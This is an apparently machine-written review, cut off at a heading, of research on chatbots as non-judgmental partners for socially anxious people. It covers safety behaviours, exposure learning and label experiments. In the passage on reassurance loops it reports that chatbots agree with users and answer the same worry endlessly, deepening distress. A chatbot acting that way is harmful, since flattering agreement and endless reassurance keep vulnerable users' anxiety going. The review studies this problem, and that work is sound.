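# Chatbots as non-judgmental conversation partners for people with social anxiety: evidence, mechanisms and limits

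## Social anxiety and what it means for a chatbot to buffer it

Social anxiety is the fear of situations in which other people might watch, judge or reject you. Some people who have it talk to chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text to reply in ordinary language. They do so because they do not expect a machine to think badly of them. Researchers have begun to ask whether the relief they feel lasts once they are back among people.

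A student might have a point to make in a seminar but never make it, because she expects her voice to shake and the others to find the point stupid. The evening before the next class, she types it into a chatbot, gets a friendly reply, and rewords it until it sounds right. By then she is calmer. The next day she might speak, or she might sit silent and go back to the chatbot that evening. She might also speak but decide afterwards that she only got through it because she had rehearsed. The chatbot calmed her in all three cases, but in at least the last two she is as afraid of the seminar as before.

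Many people sometimes feel some of this fear. Clinicians call it social anxiety disorder (social phobia in older sources) when it lasts and impairs a person's life. The American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR, requires symptoms that last at least six months and cause significant distress or impairment, according to *Prevalence and Severity of Social Anxiety Symptoms*. The central fear is of negative evaluation, or being judged badly by others. People with this fear may still want company. *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict between wanting company and dreading rejection. This conflict partly explains the appeal of a conversation partner that seems unable to reject anyone.

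Good recent figures on how common social anxiety disorder is come from Australia, where government interviewers gave 15,893 people a full diagnostic interview between 2020 and 2022. *The epidemiology of mental and substance use disorders in Australia 2020–22* (Slade, Vescovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.7% had had the disorder within the past twelve months, including 17.2% of those aged 16 to 25 and 2.4% of those over 65. Only 52% of the households approached took part in full, so the decimals are not very reliable. An often-quoted American figure of 7.1%, from the US National Institute of Mental Health's page *Social Anxiety Disorder*, is close to the overall Australian rate but is based on interviews from 2001 to 2003. Rates are lower worldwide. *The cross-national epidemiology of social anxiety disorder* (Stein, Lim and colleagues, 2017) pooled 28 surveys with 142,405 respondents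 and found a twelve-month rate of 2.4% overall, 3.1% in high-income countries and 1.0% in the poorest group of countries.

Social anxiety disorder tends to start early and persist. Leigh and Clark (2018), in *Understanding Social Anxiety Disorder in Adolescents and Improving Treatment Outcomes*, put the median age of onset at 13 and cite an American study in which only 37% of adults recovered over twelve years. This persistence is surprising because socially anxious people meet others every day, and most of those meetings go tolerably well. Something must stop these good experiences from reducing their anxiety.

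### The cycle that keeps the fear going

Much current treatment is based on a model that the psychologists David M. Clark and Adrian Wells published in 1995. The model starts with a person's beliefs about how they have to come across. The student thinks she must always sound intelligent. When she enters the room, she predicts that she won't or, in an example from *Treating social anxiety disorder remotely with cognitive therapy*, that she will have nothing to say. She then turns her attention inward and monitors her voice and her hot face. She takes how she feels as evidence of how she looks, so she believes a slight blush is bright red. Because she hardly watches the others, she may well miss signs of approval, such as nodding.

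To head off disaster, she avoids eye contact, keeps her remarks short and agrees with whoever spoke last. Psychologists call these safety behaviours. They are meant to make a person feel safer in a feared situation, but they prevent her from learning that the fear was exaggerated. If nobody laughs, she credits the precaution. Or she says nothing at all, and her relief when the hour ends makes silence the easier choice next time. The relief is short, however. Leigh and Clark describe a "post-mortem" that can go on for days and sometimes weeks, in which the person goes back over the event in detail. Since her attention was on her own feelings, she reviews those and usually concludes that she failed, so she expects the next seminar to go worse.

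Leigh and Clark count preparing topics in advance among the safety behaviours. Adamis, Gardner and Olatunji (2026), in *Does Cognitive Control Help or Hurt Social Anxiety?*, also include rehearsing what one will say. They use the term "misattributions of safety" for the mistaken belief that a precaution prevented rejection, when rejection was never very likely. On this reading, the evening with the chatbot did not help the student.

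But safety behaviours differ in how they affect other people. Some avoid contact, such as looking away or speaking less, while others, including preparation, are meant to make a good impression. In an experiment that Leigh and Clark cite, both kinds made people more anxious during a conversation, but only the avoidant kind put the conversation partner off. A rehearsed remark could therefore impress the whole seminar and leave the student just as afraid. Rehearsal may at least get her to speak, though. Exposure, which means deliberately and repeatedly facing a feared situation so that the fear weakens, cannot begin while she stays silent, so a rehearsal that she later drops might be a sensible first step.

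Much of the evidence for the cycle is correlational. *Cognitive and behavioural processes in adolescents with social anxiety disorder* (Leigh, Percy and colleagues, 2023) compared 90 adolescents who had the disorder with 58 who had a different anxiety disorder and 45 from the community. Those with social anxiety disorder reported more negative thoughts about social situations and more safety behaviours than either comparison group, but the comparison can't show whether the thoughts and behaviours cause the anxiety or result from it. Experiments cited by Adamis and colleagues provide firmer support, because people's social anxiety fell when they cut back their safety behaviours. Therapists build on this in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that changes beliefs and habits that keep a problem going. In the version based on Clark and Wells's model, patients enter feared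 situations without their usual precautions and see whether their predictions come true.

### Questionnaires and cut-offs

Researchers mostly measure social anxiety with questionnaires, and four scales are common. On the Liebowitz Social Anxiety Scale, respondents rate both their fear and their avoidance of 24 situations from 0 to 3, so totals range from 0 to 144. A score of 30 is the usual cut-off for probable disorder. According to *The impact of social phobia on willingness to communicate*, scores between 30 and 60 indicate anxiety in a limited range of situations.

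The Social Phobia Inventory (SPIN) has 17 items on fear, avoidance and physical discomfort over the past week, and is scored from 0 to 68. In *Psychometric performance of the social phobia inventory (SPIN)*, Oladejo, Ajele and Idemudia (2026) reviewed 41 studies and found that most cut-offs lie between 19 and 24. Pooled sensitivity was 0.81 and specificity 0.80, meaning that the scale correctly identified 81% of people with the disorder and 80% of those without it. Some researchers use a much higher cut-off, such as 31 in *Internet-Based Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for College Students*, which classes scores of 19 to 30 as mild. A person who scores 22 could therefore count as a probable case in one study and a mild one in another.

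The Social Interaction Anxiety Scale (0 to 80) measures fear of dealing with other people, rather than fear of performing or eating in front of them. Its usual cut-off is 34. *Gender Matters* reports an average of 19 for undergraduates and averages of roughly 35 to 50 for people with a diagnosis.

The fear of negative evaluation scale measures the worry at the centre of the cycle, with items such as "I am afraid that others will not approve of me". Its versions have different lengths and scoring ranges, which causes confusion. The original has 30 true-or-false items and a maximum score of 30, according to *Group cognitive behavior therapy for Japanese patients with social anxiety disorder*. The brief version has 12 items and is scored from 12 to 60. Baldanzini, Bottesi and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric properties of the brief fear of negative evaluation scale*, tested an eight-item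 form with a maximum of 32. A score of 30 is the maximum on the original, close to the maximum on the eight-item form, and below the midpoint on the 12-item version. The fear ranges from almost none to enough that people avoid anything that might involve judgement.

Many people who score above a questionnaire's cut-off do not have social anxiety disorder. Suppose 1,000 adults fill in the SPIN and 77 of them have the disorder, which is the Australian rate. At the pooled accuracy, about 62 of the 77 score above the cut-off, and so do about 185 of the 923 without the disorder. Only one in four of those above the cut-off has it. False positives like these help explain why *Social anxiety in young people* (Jefferies and Ungar, 2020) found 36% of 6,825 people aged 16 to 29 in seven countries above the cut-off on the Social Interaction Anxiety Scale, about twice the rate that interviewers found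 among young Australians. When a chatbot study describes its participants as socially anxious, it matters a good deal whether that means a diagnosis, a SPIN score of 40 or a SPIN score of 20.

### What the chatbot is there to do

The student used her chatbot as a rehearsal partner. *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more deliberate tool for the same stage of the cycle, before the feared event. The chatbot asks about a situation such as a party or a job interview, including what the user sees and hears there, then writes the scene as a script and turns it into a recording for repeated listening.

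Other people turn to a chatbot to talk about a bad encounter afterwards, while they are still going over what happened. A good reply might correct their judgment of how it went, but one that only soothes them might keep the review going. In a group task, a chatbot can be a teammate, which changes the feared situation while it is happening because part of the talk is with a machine. Companion chatbots such as Replika, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional company, may replace some encounters altogether. A chatbot or similar system can also be part of a treatment. In the trial *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, the AI supplies feedback within a course of therapy whose other contents do not depend on it.

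Results from one role say little about another. It also matters what "buffering" means. In general the word stands for weakening the harm that a stressful event does to a person, and there is a formal statistical test for it. Here the stressful event is a social threat, and the statement that chatbots buffer social anxiety can mean any of four things, each harder to establish than the one before:

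1. Relief: people feel less afraid while talking to the machine than they would with a person.
2. Participation with the machine: they tell it more, or take a fuller part in a task with it, than they would with a person.
3. Transfer: afterwards they are less afraid among people and take more part there.
4. Clinical improvement: their social anxiety falls by an amount that matters in daily life, and stays down.

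The student had relief and participation by bedtime. She could have both every evening for a year without any transfer, and if the Clark and Wells model is right, those evenings might even delay transfer. Transfer can also occur without clinical improvement, for instance if she starts to speak in that one seminar but still eats lunch alone because she dreads the canteen.

### What each kind of study can establish

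A randomised trial assigns people to the chatbot or a comparison group by chance. Given enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the treatment. How to interpret that difference depends on what the comparison group received. Leigh and Clark's review describes two trials of group CBT. In one, adolescent girls who received it improved more than girls who received nothing. In the other, adolescents who received it did no better than those who received a supportive, educational therapy. Similarly, people who use a chatbot may improve more than people on a waiting list because they get attention, or because they sit down each week to think about the problem. If the researchers measured fear only during the chat, even a careful randomised trial tests only for immediate relief.

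Researchers often report such differences as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A d of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium. In the study by Adamis and colleagues, the high-anxiety group averaged 37.8 on the Social Interaction Anxiety Scale and the low-anxiety group 17.0, with a spread of about 11.5, so d was about 1.8. It was this large because they recruited people from the two ends of the scale.

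In an uncontrolled before-and-after study, everyone uses the chatbot, and researchers compare their scores before and after. Scores may fall because of the chatbot, but people tend to sign up when they feel worst, and some get better anyway. In the trial with adolescent girls, the untreated group had also improved by the one-year follow-up, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. The test of the scene-writing chatbot was even less rigorous, which is appropriate for a feasibility study. Nineteen people aged 18 to 23 used it for two weeks, then answered a survey about how they thought their anxiety had changed. They averaged 20 on the SPIN, and Wang and colleagues had excluded anyone in the severe range. One participant said the tool had helped a lot with an interview because they knew beforehand what to do. That could be the beginning of recovery or a classic misattribution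 of safety, and there is no way to tell which from a study of this design.

Researchers use mediation analysis to look for the mechanism behind an effect. Suppose students randomly assigned to practise with a chatbot speak up more in class, and researchers suspect this is because they expect less judgement. The analysis estimates how much the practice lowers expected judgement (*a*) and, among students who had the same practice, how much more they speak for each point lower they score on expected judgement (*b*). The product *a* × *b* estimates the part of the effect that occurs through expected judgement. Because only the practice was randomly assigned, *b* is still a correlation, and something else, such as having a friend in the class, could explain it. If the researchers measured expected judgement and speaking at the same time, they also can't tell which changed first.

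Researchers can ask the same people the same questions months apart to check whether anxious people later use chatbots more, or whether heavy users are later more anxious. A single survey cannot separate these two possibilities. Even a repeated survey can mislead if something else causes both changes. For example, someone who moves to a new city may become both more anxious and fonder of a chatbot. Surveys that draw a new sample each time support fewer conclusions. Slade and colleagues used Australian surveys from 2007 and 2020–22 to show that the odds of an anxiety disorder among people aged 16 to 25 had nearly tripled, but researchers cannot tell from such data how any one person's anxiety changed, whether or not that person used a chatbot.

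## Theories of why a chatbot partner might help or hold back recovery

Psychologists have several mostly compatible explanations for why someone with social anxiety would feel calmer with a chatbot than with a person. They disagree about how this calm then affects the fear of people. The disagreement often centers on a single property of the chatbot, such as its ability to answer the same question any number of times.

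### Why a machine is easier to talk to

Mind perception theory describes the kinds of mind people attribute to other beings. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray and colleagues (2007) asked volunteers to compare characters including a frog, a baby, God and a sociable robot. The answers often fell along two dimensions: agency, the capacity to think, plan and act, and experience, the capacity to sense and feel. Bower reports in *Two dimensions of mind perception* that volunteers gave God a lot of agency and little experience. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) think it premature to conclude that people divide mental life into just these two. Their objection may not matter much for the argument about chatbots, which depends only on the premise that people think machines feel very little.

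Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) build on that premise in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*. They reason that a being that feels little has no social motives, so it has no reason to think less of someone or hold a confession against her. They conclude that its opinion of her doesn't matter, and so her fear of negative evaluation falls.

In a pilot study, Raveendhran and Foulk asked 199 employed American adults how capable they expected humans and AI systems to be of judging people negatively. The average rating on a 7-point scale was 6.20 for humans and 3.76 for AI. The gap for empathy was wider, at 6.41 against 2.69. But the AI rating for judgement was just below the midpoint, so the average respondent had not ruled out being judged by a machine. The questions also measured perceived capacity, while the argument depends on motive, and Raveendhran and Foulk acknowledge that their studies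 do not separate the two. More capable chatbots may weaken the effect if people relax because they think a chatbot can't form an opinion of them, but it could survive if they relax because they think a chatbot has no reason to care.

Raveendhran and Foulk also cite findings that complicate the agency side, in which people sometimes regard AI as highly competent and hold it to stricter standards of accuracy than humans. The student from the seminar might not mind a chatbot's contempt, since she doesn't believe the contempt is real, but she might still be crushed if it told her that her point was weak, because she would assume it was right.

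A socially anxious student can also feel safe with a chatbot because nothing she types has social consequences. This reason is separate from the chatbot's lack of feelings. A stranger on a train can despise her remark but can't repeat it to her classmates, while software that sent her drafts to her tutor could harm her without feeling anything. Believing that a person is observing also seems to matter. In an experiment described in the New Statesman, people reported less fear of negative evaluation when they thought a virtual interviewer was fully automated than when they thought a person was operating it.

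She also controls the conversation. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* lists this control and replies on demand among the attractions for socially anxious users. She can take ten minutes over a sentence, whereas in the seminar even a ten-second pause would feel catastrophic to her. She can also close the window halfway through without apologizing.

These three routes explain relief. Rehearsal is the most likely to also help her when she is with other people, because it could give her the confidence to speak. Rehearsal counts as a safety behaviour, but *The effects of safety behaviors during exposure therapy for anxiety* (Blakey and Abramowitz, 2016) sets out a case for tolerating such precautions, which can make exposure more bearable, help a person approach what she fears and give her a sense of control. A meta-analysis cited in the paper found the evidence too inconclusive to recommend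 either removing or adding safety behaviours during exposure. Blakey and Abramowitz think these behaviours generally interfere with exposure, and advise therapists to phase them out as soon as the patient is willing.

Rehearsal might also teach something directly. In *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, Berwian, Hitchcock and colleagues (2025) distinguish between what a person can work out from an explicit picture of the world and what they have learned by trial and error. The student may know that nobody will laugh and still feel sick when she speaks. Berwian and colleagues suggest that vividly imagining a scene provides "pseudo-experiences" that could retrain trial-and-error learning, which is slower and automatic. A chatbot playing a sceptical classmate might make the imagined seminar more vivid. Berwian and colleagues offer the mechanism as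 a hypothesis to test and do not recommend that clinics change treatment because of it.

Research on workplace feedback shows a drawback to all this. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a "social buffer" that people find easier to confide in than a colleague. But people also give the agent no social authority, so they find its feedback easy to ignore. In earlier work that the paper describes, participants happily told an agent about colleagues who talked too much, but those colleagues carried on as before. Houtti and colleagues then had their agent ask each person to set a goal and recall a time when they had fallen short of it. In a laboratory study of 28 people, speaking times became more balanced, so low authority need not make an agent useless. Still, if people don't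 care about a chatbot's disapproval, its praise may not mean much to them either.

### Buffering as an equation

Research on friends and family gives the word "buffering" an exact meaning. Cohen and Wills (1985), in *Stress, Social Support, and the Buffering Hypothesis*, reviewed studies of informal support and compared two ways in which it might work. Support might do people good whatever is happening in their lives, which is a main effect. Or it might help only, or mainly, when they are under stress, which is buffering. Cohen and Wills describe the statistical test in words. As an equation, it is:

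distress = *a* + *b*(stress) + *c*(support) + *d*(stress × support)

Here *a* is the distress of someone with no stress and no support, *b* is how much each unit of stress adds to distress when there is no support, and *c* is how much each unit of support changes distress when there is no stress. The coefficient *d* (not the effect size *d*) is how much each unit of support changes the effect of stress. Each unit of stress therefore adds *b* + *d*(support) to distress, so support buffers against stress only if *d* is negative.

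As an invented example, suppose *a* is 20, *b* is 4, and support is 1 for people with a chatbot and 0 for people without. Suppose also that half of everyone's days are calm and half are bad.

| | Calm day (stress 0) | Bad day (stress 5) | Average distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Chatbot with a main effect only (*c* = −5, *d* = 0) | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| Chatbot with a buffering effect only (*c* = 0, *d* = −2) | 20 | 30 | 25 |

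The chatbot lowers average distress by five points in both cases but acts as a buffer only in the bottom row, so a lower average doesn't show buffering. To test for buffering, researchers need people at two or more levels of stress, with and without support. They also need a large sample, because statistical interactions of this kind are hard to detect. In their first two experiments, Raveendhran and Foulk put every participant through the same rude encounter with a simulated boss. This design is sensible for comparing a human comforter with a machine, but *d* can't be estimated without a calm group.

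Cohen and Wills also argue that support has to match the need, as when money helps with an unpaid bill or company helps with loneliness. Because stress often threatens self-esteem, they expect esteem support, meaning information that others value and accept you, to help with a wide range of stressful events. A chatbot may struggle to provide this. A socially anxious person needs to believe that people accept her, but if mind perception theory is right, she feels safe with a chatbot precisely because she doesn't think it can accept or reject anyone. A chatbot may do better at informational support, for example by suggesting a less alarming reading of a classmate's frown.

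Social support seems to buffer anxious people against stress when it comes from humans. In a large sample of new college students, *Social skills and the stress-protective role of social support* (1986) found that believing support was available protected against depressed mood under stress, and that controlling for social anxiety did not change this. Cohen and Wills (1985) did not consider apps, so applying their theory to an app that takes the place of friends is an extrapolation.

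The word "available" matters in that finding because, in Cohen and Wills's account, support can work before anything has gone wrong. A person who expects help may see less threat in the situation, so the student might walk into the canteen more calmly because she has the chatbot on her phone. Therapists who use exposure would be suspicious of this effect. Blakey and Abramowitz list using a phone in public as a safety behaviour of people who fear that others will think them loners. By buffering her stress at Tuesday's lunch, the chatbot could keep her from learning anything from it.

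### How relief can keep a fear going

A student who stays silent in a seminar for the relief it brings might, for the same relief, open a chatbot at home instead of messaging a classmate. Seeking reassurance can have a similar effect. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* notes that it brings short-term relief but reinforces distress over the long term, and that generative AI is a new and always available source of reassurance.

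Ashley Golden and Elias Aboujaoude proposed a fuller version of this idea in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. Their model covers obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and anxiety disorders and is not specific to social anxiety. Aboujaoude, a psychiatrist at Stanford, described the loop in an interview with Hepburn for *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*. A person asks a chatbot about a doubt, and the reply calms her at once. When the calm wears off and the doubt returns, only the same immediate reassurance will settle it, so she asks again, and the habit strengthens.

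Other people normally interrupt the cycle of seeking reassurance. Aboujaoude gives the example of someone who keeps asking a partner whether the stove is off. After three or four rounds, the partner stops answering and the questioner starts to feel embarrassed. A therapist would deliberately set limits so that the patient learns to calm down without help. Chatbots don't impose such limits, and Aboujaoude adds that they sound authoritative and tend to agree with the user. One of his patients used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip and now spends ten to twelve, because a chatbot will keep improving the route for as long as he asks.

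That patient's problem is perfectionism, and the model is based on what psychiatrists see in their clinics, where they are unlikely to see people whose chatbot use does no harm. But the same pattern could plausibly occur in social anxiety. After the seminar, the student asks whether she sounded stupid. A friend would reassure her twice and then change the subject, but she can go over every sentence with the chatbot until midnight, which looks a lot like the "post-mortem" in Clark and Wells's cycle.

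The lack of friction that Aboujaoude describes is also what makes chatbots attractive, which makes it hard to settle whether they help or hold back recovery. Without embarrassment, a person with social anxiety can finally say what they are afraid of, but they can also keep repeating it.

### What a harmless conversation teaches

Even a student who never seeks reassurance may get little from talking to a chatbot, if exposure works the way many researchers now think it does. *Maximizing Exposure Therapy* (Craske, Treanor and colleagues, 2014) sets out an account called inhibitory learning, in which exposure builds a new link, for example between speaking up and nothing bad happening. This link competes with the old one between speaking up and humiliation, but doesn't erase it. The new link forms when the person predicts rejection and is surprised that it doesn't come, which Craske and colleagues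 call expectancy violation. The aim isn't to feel calm, and they cite several studies in which the drop in fear by the end of exposure didn't predict how afraid people were later.

A partner who cannot judge is a poor source of surprise. If the student never expected the chatbot to reject her, its friendly reply contradicts nothing she believes, and her belief that people will reject her goes untested. Berwian and colleagues write the underlying learning rule as a formula. Adapted to fear, with *F* for the harm a person expects and *H* for the harm that occurs, it becomes:

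new *F* = old *F* + *α*(*H* − old *F*)

The term in brackets is the surprise, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how fast she learns. If she expects no harm and none comes, the surprise is zero and her expectation stays the same.

She might still learn a little, because she may not see the chatbot as wholly unlike a person. In Berwian and colleagues' framework, people sort events into types of situation ("latent causes") and keep a separate expectation for each. When they are unsure which type they are in, they update each expectation in proportion to how likely they think that type is. If she reacts to the chat as if there were a one-in-five chance that it is the kind of conversation in which others judge her, about a fifth of the learning applies to her fear of people.

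Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose her fear of speaking to people starts at 0.8, and each harmless talk with a person reduces it by 20%. After ten talks it is about 0.09. If only a fifth of the learning carries over from a chatbot, each chat reduces her fear by 4%, and after ten chats it is still about 0.53. She would need about 55 chats to match ten human conversations. The fifth is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Chats would work as well as human conversations if all the learning carried over, and would not reduce her fear at all if none did.

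Craske and colleagues describe how a fear can return with time, in a new setting or after an unrelated setback. For example, someone who had learned to ask questions in work meetings might become afraid again after a rejection elsewhere. Fear that fades only in the presence of a therapist tends to come back when the patient is alone. A chatbot window is an even narrower setting than a clinic, so fear that fades there may also return in other settings.

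Under this theory, the timing of help also matters. Craske and colleagues avoid telling patients beforehand that the feared outcome is unlikely, because this reduces the surprise when it doesn't happen. They discuss it afterwards, asking what the patient predicted and what happened. By their reasoning, a chatbot could weaken what the student learns from the seminar if it persuades her the night before that nobody will laugh. It could strengthen that learning by asking her the same questions afterwards.

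Berwian and colleagues, however, think a very large surprise may lead a person to treat the event as a separate, safe kind of situation, which leaves the old fear intact and able to return. Moderate surprises might change the old expectation itself. If so, a student who arrives slightly calmer after rehearsing might learn more slowly but more durably. The basic claim about surprise also needs better evidence. Gromer, Hildebrandt and Stegmann (2023) wrote in *The Role of Expectancy Violation in Extinction Learning* that causal evidence for the assumptions of the inhibitory learning model "remains elusive".

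Therapists have already faced this problem in practice. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Exposure Therapy* (2026) describes a woman with a fear of vomiting who talked to ChatGPT during frightening exposures. It asked her general knowledge questions, and she reported that her anxiety dropped sharply within seconds. To keep the chatbot from becoming a safety behaviour, her clinicians kept the conversations to seven minutes and explained the limits beforehand. Craske and colleagues consider distraction an especially harmful safety behaviour because it draws attention away from the fact that nothing bad is happening.

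Some mental health chatbots may leave out exposure. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) found no significant benefit for anxiety. One possible reason it suggests is that only one of the reviewed studies used exposure.

### Extra company or a replacement

A chatbot's effect on recovery depends more on what the user would have done without it than on how much it teaches. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, applies three older hypotheses about online contact to this question. According to the compensation hypothesis, people who have few friends, or who find it hard to meet others, get something online that they would otherwise go without. Under the enhancement hypothesis, people who already have good relationships benefit more, because they can turn what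 they get online into more contact offline. According to the displacement hypothesis, time online replaces time with people and weakens users' connections with others.

The toy example can cover all three. The table uses the same invented rates, with a 20% fall for each talk with a person and 4% for each chat with a chatbot.

| What the student does | Fear of people afterwards |
|---|---|
| Talks to nobody | 0.80 |
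| Ten chats with the chatbot | 0.53 |
| Ten chats, which give her the courage for three talks with people | 0.27 |
| Five chats and five talks with people | 0.21 |
| Ten talks with people | 0.09 |
| Ten chats and ten talks with people | 0.06 |

Ten chats lower fear from 0.80 to 0.53 in a student who would otherwise have talked to nobody. But a student who has ten chats instead of ten conversations with people ends up with about six times as much fear as if she had talked to people, and replacing only five of the conversations leaves her with more than twice as much. A student who chats as well as seeing people gains very little from the chats themselves, so if enhancement happens, it probably works by some other route, such as help in wording an invitation.

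The three talks in the middle of the table take her from 0.53 to 0.27, nearly as large a drop as the ten chats produced. If a chatbot's main value is to get people to the first real conversation, it could be worth using even if it teaches poorly.

Displacement could also do harm that the toy example leaves out. In the 1986 study of college students, social anxiety, social competence and willingness to disclose personal information predicted how friendships and support developed over the following 22 weeks. A first-year student who spends those weeks with a chatbot may miss the period when other students are also looking for friends. To test for displacement directly, researchers have to record how much time people spend with each other. Hu found that students who felt more supported by chatbots were later more socially anxious, but did not measure time spent with other people and so does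 not claim that chatbots replaced it.

### Where the predictions differ

Nearly all of these theories predict relief during the chat, so that relief cannot help to choose between them. How it relates to later fear is more informative. If calm practice builds confidence, the students who feel most at ease with the chatbot should be among those who improve most in the seminar. If improvement depends on surprise, ease should predict little or nothing, and students who slightly fear the chatbot's opinion should gain more than those who are sure it has none. Raveendhran and Foulk's argument implies the opposite pattern for comfort, which should be greatest among people who attribute the least feeling to the machine.

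Taking the chatbot away would show whether it buffers people against stress or teaches them that social situations are safe. A student who has learned that seminars are safe should stay calm without her phone, while one who was relying on it should be as frightened as ever, even if she had seemed cured the week before. If the chatbot is a buffer, it should also help more on stressful days than on quiet ones, which researchers could check by asking people about their stress and distress every evening.

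The displacement theory predicts that people have fewer conversations with other people as their chatbot use rises. The compensation theory doesn't require such a drop, and predicts that the benefit goes mainly to people who had few conversations to begin with. The enhancement theory predicts that it goes mainly to those who had many.

Two further tests would change how the chatbot responds. Researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that reassures them before a feared event or one that asks about their predictions afterward. If Craske and colleagues are right, the questions should leave people less afraid at the next event, even though the reassurance feels better at the time. Researchers could also add the friction that Aboujaoude wants, for instance by having the chatbot decline to answer the same worry a fourth time. If the loop he describes is real, users should be more uncomfortable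 that evening but ask less often by the end of the month. If they take the question to another chatbot instead, the remedy will have failed, though his account of the habit may still be right.

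## Experiments comparing a machine partner with a human one

Nearly all the theories predict that a socially anxious person will feel calmer with a chatbot than with another person. A short experiment can test this, but comparing a group that talks to a machine with a group that talks to a person can't show why their fear differs. The cause could be how the chatbot writes or what people believe about it. Several research teams have separated the two by giving everyone the same words and telling only half the participants that a machine produced them.

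### The same comfort under two labels

The largest set of such experiments is by Raveendhran and Foulk, who followed their pilot study with six more, on 3,341 people in total. In Study 1, 600 employed American adults imagined working in a university bookshop and arriving half an hour late because of a traffic jam. They listened to a recording in which their supervisor was rude to them about it, then wrote down what had happened and how they felt. Half believed they were writing to a coworker they often talked to about work, and half to an AI system. After a short wait meant to make the reply seem real, everyone heard the same recorded message of support.

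They then rated how much they feared the supporter's judgement, on items such as "I am concerned about how I came across", and how anxious they felt. People who thought an AI had comforted them scored lower on both. The effect size was −0.44 for fear of negative evaluation and −0.57 for anxiety, with smaller differences in stress (−0.37) and negative mood (−0.28). An effect of −0.57 means that a random person from the "AI" group would be less anxious than a random person from the other group about two times in three.

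A coworker might be an especially threatening confidant, so Study 2 added a third group who believed the message came from a stranger at a support hotline. Study 3 replaced the recording with live replies. All ratings in the table run from 1 to 5.

| | Source of the support | Fear of the supporter's judgement | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (October 2021, 600 people) | Same recording for all | AI 3.00, coworker 3.45 | AI 3.19, coworker 3.73 |
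| Study 2 (January 2021, 1,099 people) | Same recording for all | AI 2.80, coworker 3.21, stranger 3.12 | AI 3.26, coworker 3.59, stranger 3.50 |
| Study 3 (July to August 2023, 448 people) | Chatbot or another participant | AI 1.39, human 1.74 | No significant difference |

Only the label differed in the first two studies, so it must have caused the difference in results. In Study 2, participants feared a hotline worker's judgement about as much as a coworker's, even though a hotline worker is nearly as unlikely as a machine to tell anyone they know. This fits better with the idea from mind perception theory that people relax with a machine because it feels too little to care than with the theory that they relax because nothing they tell it can reach anyone they know. The evidence is weak, though, because the coworker was imaginary and nobody had a real reputation to lose.

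Every participant received support, so it is impossible to tell whether the AI label calmed people or the human label kept them tense. If the AI label was calming, the student who types her seminar remarks into a chatbot gets some benefit from it, but if the human label caused the tension, she would do just as well talking to nobody.

### When real people write the replies

In Study 3, participants described their last bad encounter with someone, such as a rude stranger in a restaurant or a disagreement with a coworker. They sent the description either to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo or to another participant, whom Raveendhran and Foulk had asked to be supportive. Each side could send one message. Participants again feared judgement less from the chatbot than from a human (d = −0.43), but those who heard from the chatbot were no less anxious, stressed or upset afterwards.

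Raveendhran and Foulk had not predicted a difference in well-being in this study because they expected the quality of the replies to vary so much. Even so, with 448 people, an anxiety difference as large as the one in Study 1 would almost certainly have shown up, and the smaller one from Study 2 probably would have too. A single message from an untrained stranger apparently left people about as calm as a chatbot's message did, even though they worried slightly more about what the stranger thought.

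Participants worried little in either case, since a score of 1 means "not at all". Oddly, people in Study 1 feared the judgement of an AI (3.00) more than people in Study 3 feared that of a live human (1.74). Perhaps the supervisor's rudeness left the Study 1 participants feeling judged in general, and this affected their answers about the supporter.

Studies 4 to 6 were about empathy. Raveendhran and Foulk reasoned that people expect so little empathy from a machine that it can easily exceed their expectations. In Study 4 (499 people) and Study 5 (294 people), everyone had a live conversation with the same chatbot, now running on GPT-4o, but half believed they were talking to a trained hotline worker. All participants then rated their partner's empathy from 0 to 100, where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected". In Study 4, the average rating was 71.9 under the AI label and 65.5 under the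 human label (d = 0.28). In Study 5, the averages were 59.3 and 50.1 respectively (d = 0.35).

These scores don't mean that people found the AI more empathetic than a human. Before the conversation, participants in Study 4 rated AI's capacity for empathy at 2.77 out of 7 and humans' at 6.18. An AI could therefore easily exceed what people expected of it and still seem less empathetic than a person who only just met expectations.

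People in Study 5 also said they could count on the "AI" more to make them feel better after bad encounters (3.00 against 2.59 on a 5-point scale), and they reported expressing negative emotions more freely. But Raveendhran and Foulk counted the negative-emotion words people had written and found no difference between the two groups. They also estimated that the belief that the supporter could help with future problems contributed several times as much to the better ratings as exceeded expectations did. Study 5 was the only one of the six studies that Raveendhran and Foulk had not preregistered, so its results are best treated as tentative.

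Study 6 (401 people) again used real human supporters, this time in a back-and-forth conversation, and people rated the human and AI support as about equally effective. The AI label had an advantage in Studies 1, 2 and 5, where the same recording or chatbot supplied the support under both labels, but the overall advantage disappeared in Studies 3 and 6, where real people wrote the human replies. Human comfort may have had some benefit, possibly the sense of being heard, that made up for the extra fear of judgement. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2024), which Raveendhran and Foulk cite, people felt less heard by a message once they learned that an AI had written it.

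Doubts about whether participants believed the label affect Studies 4 and 5 more than the rest. Raveendhran and Foulk did not ask participants about this because they feared the question would reveal the deception. Someone who suspected that the "hotline worker" was a chatbot might well have rated it lower for the deception.

### Why the mediation analysis does not settle the mechanism

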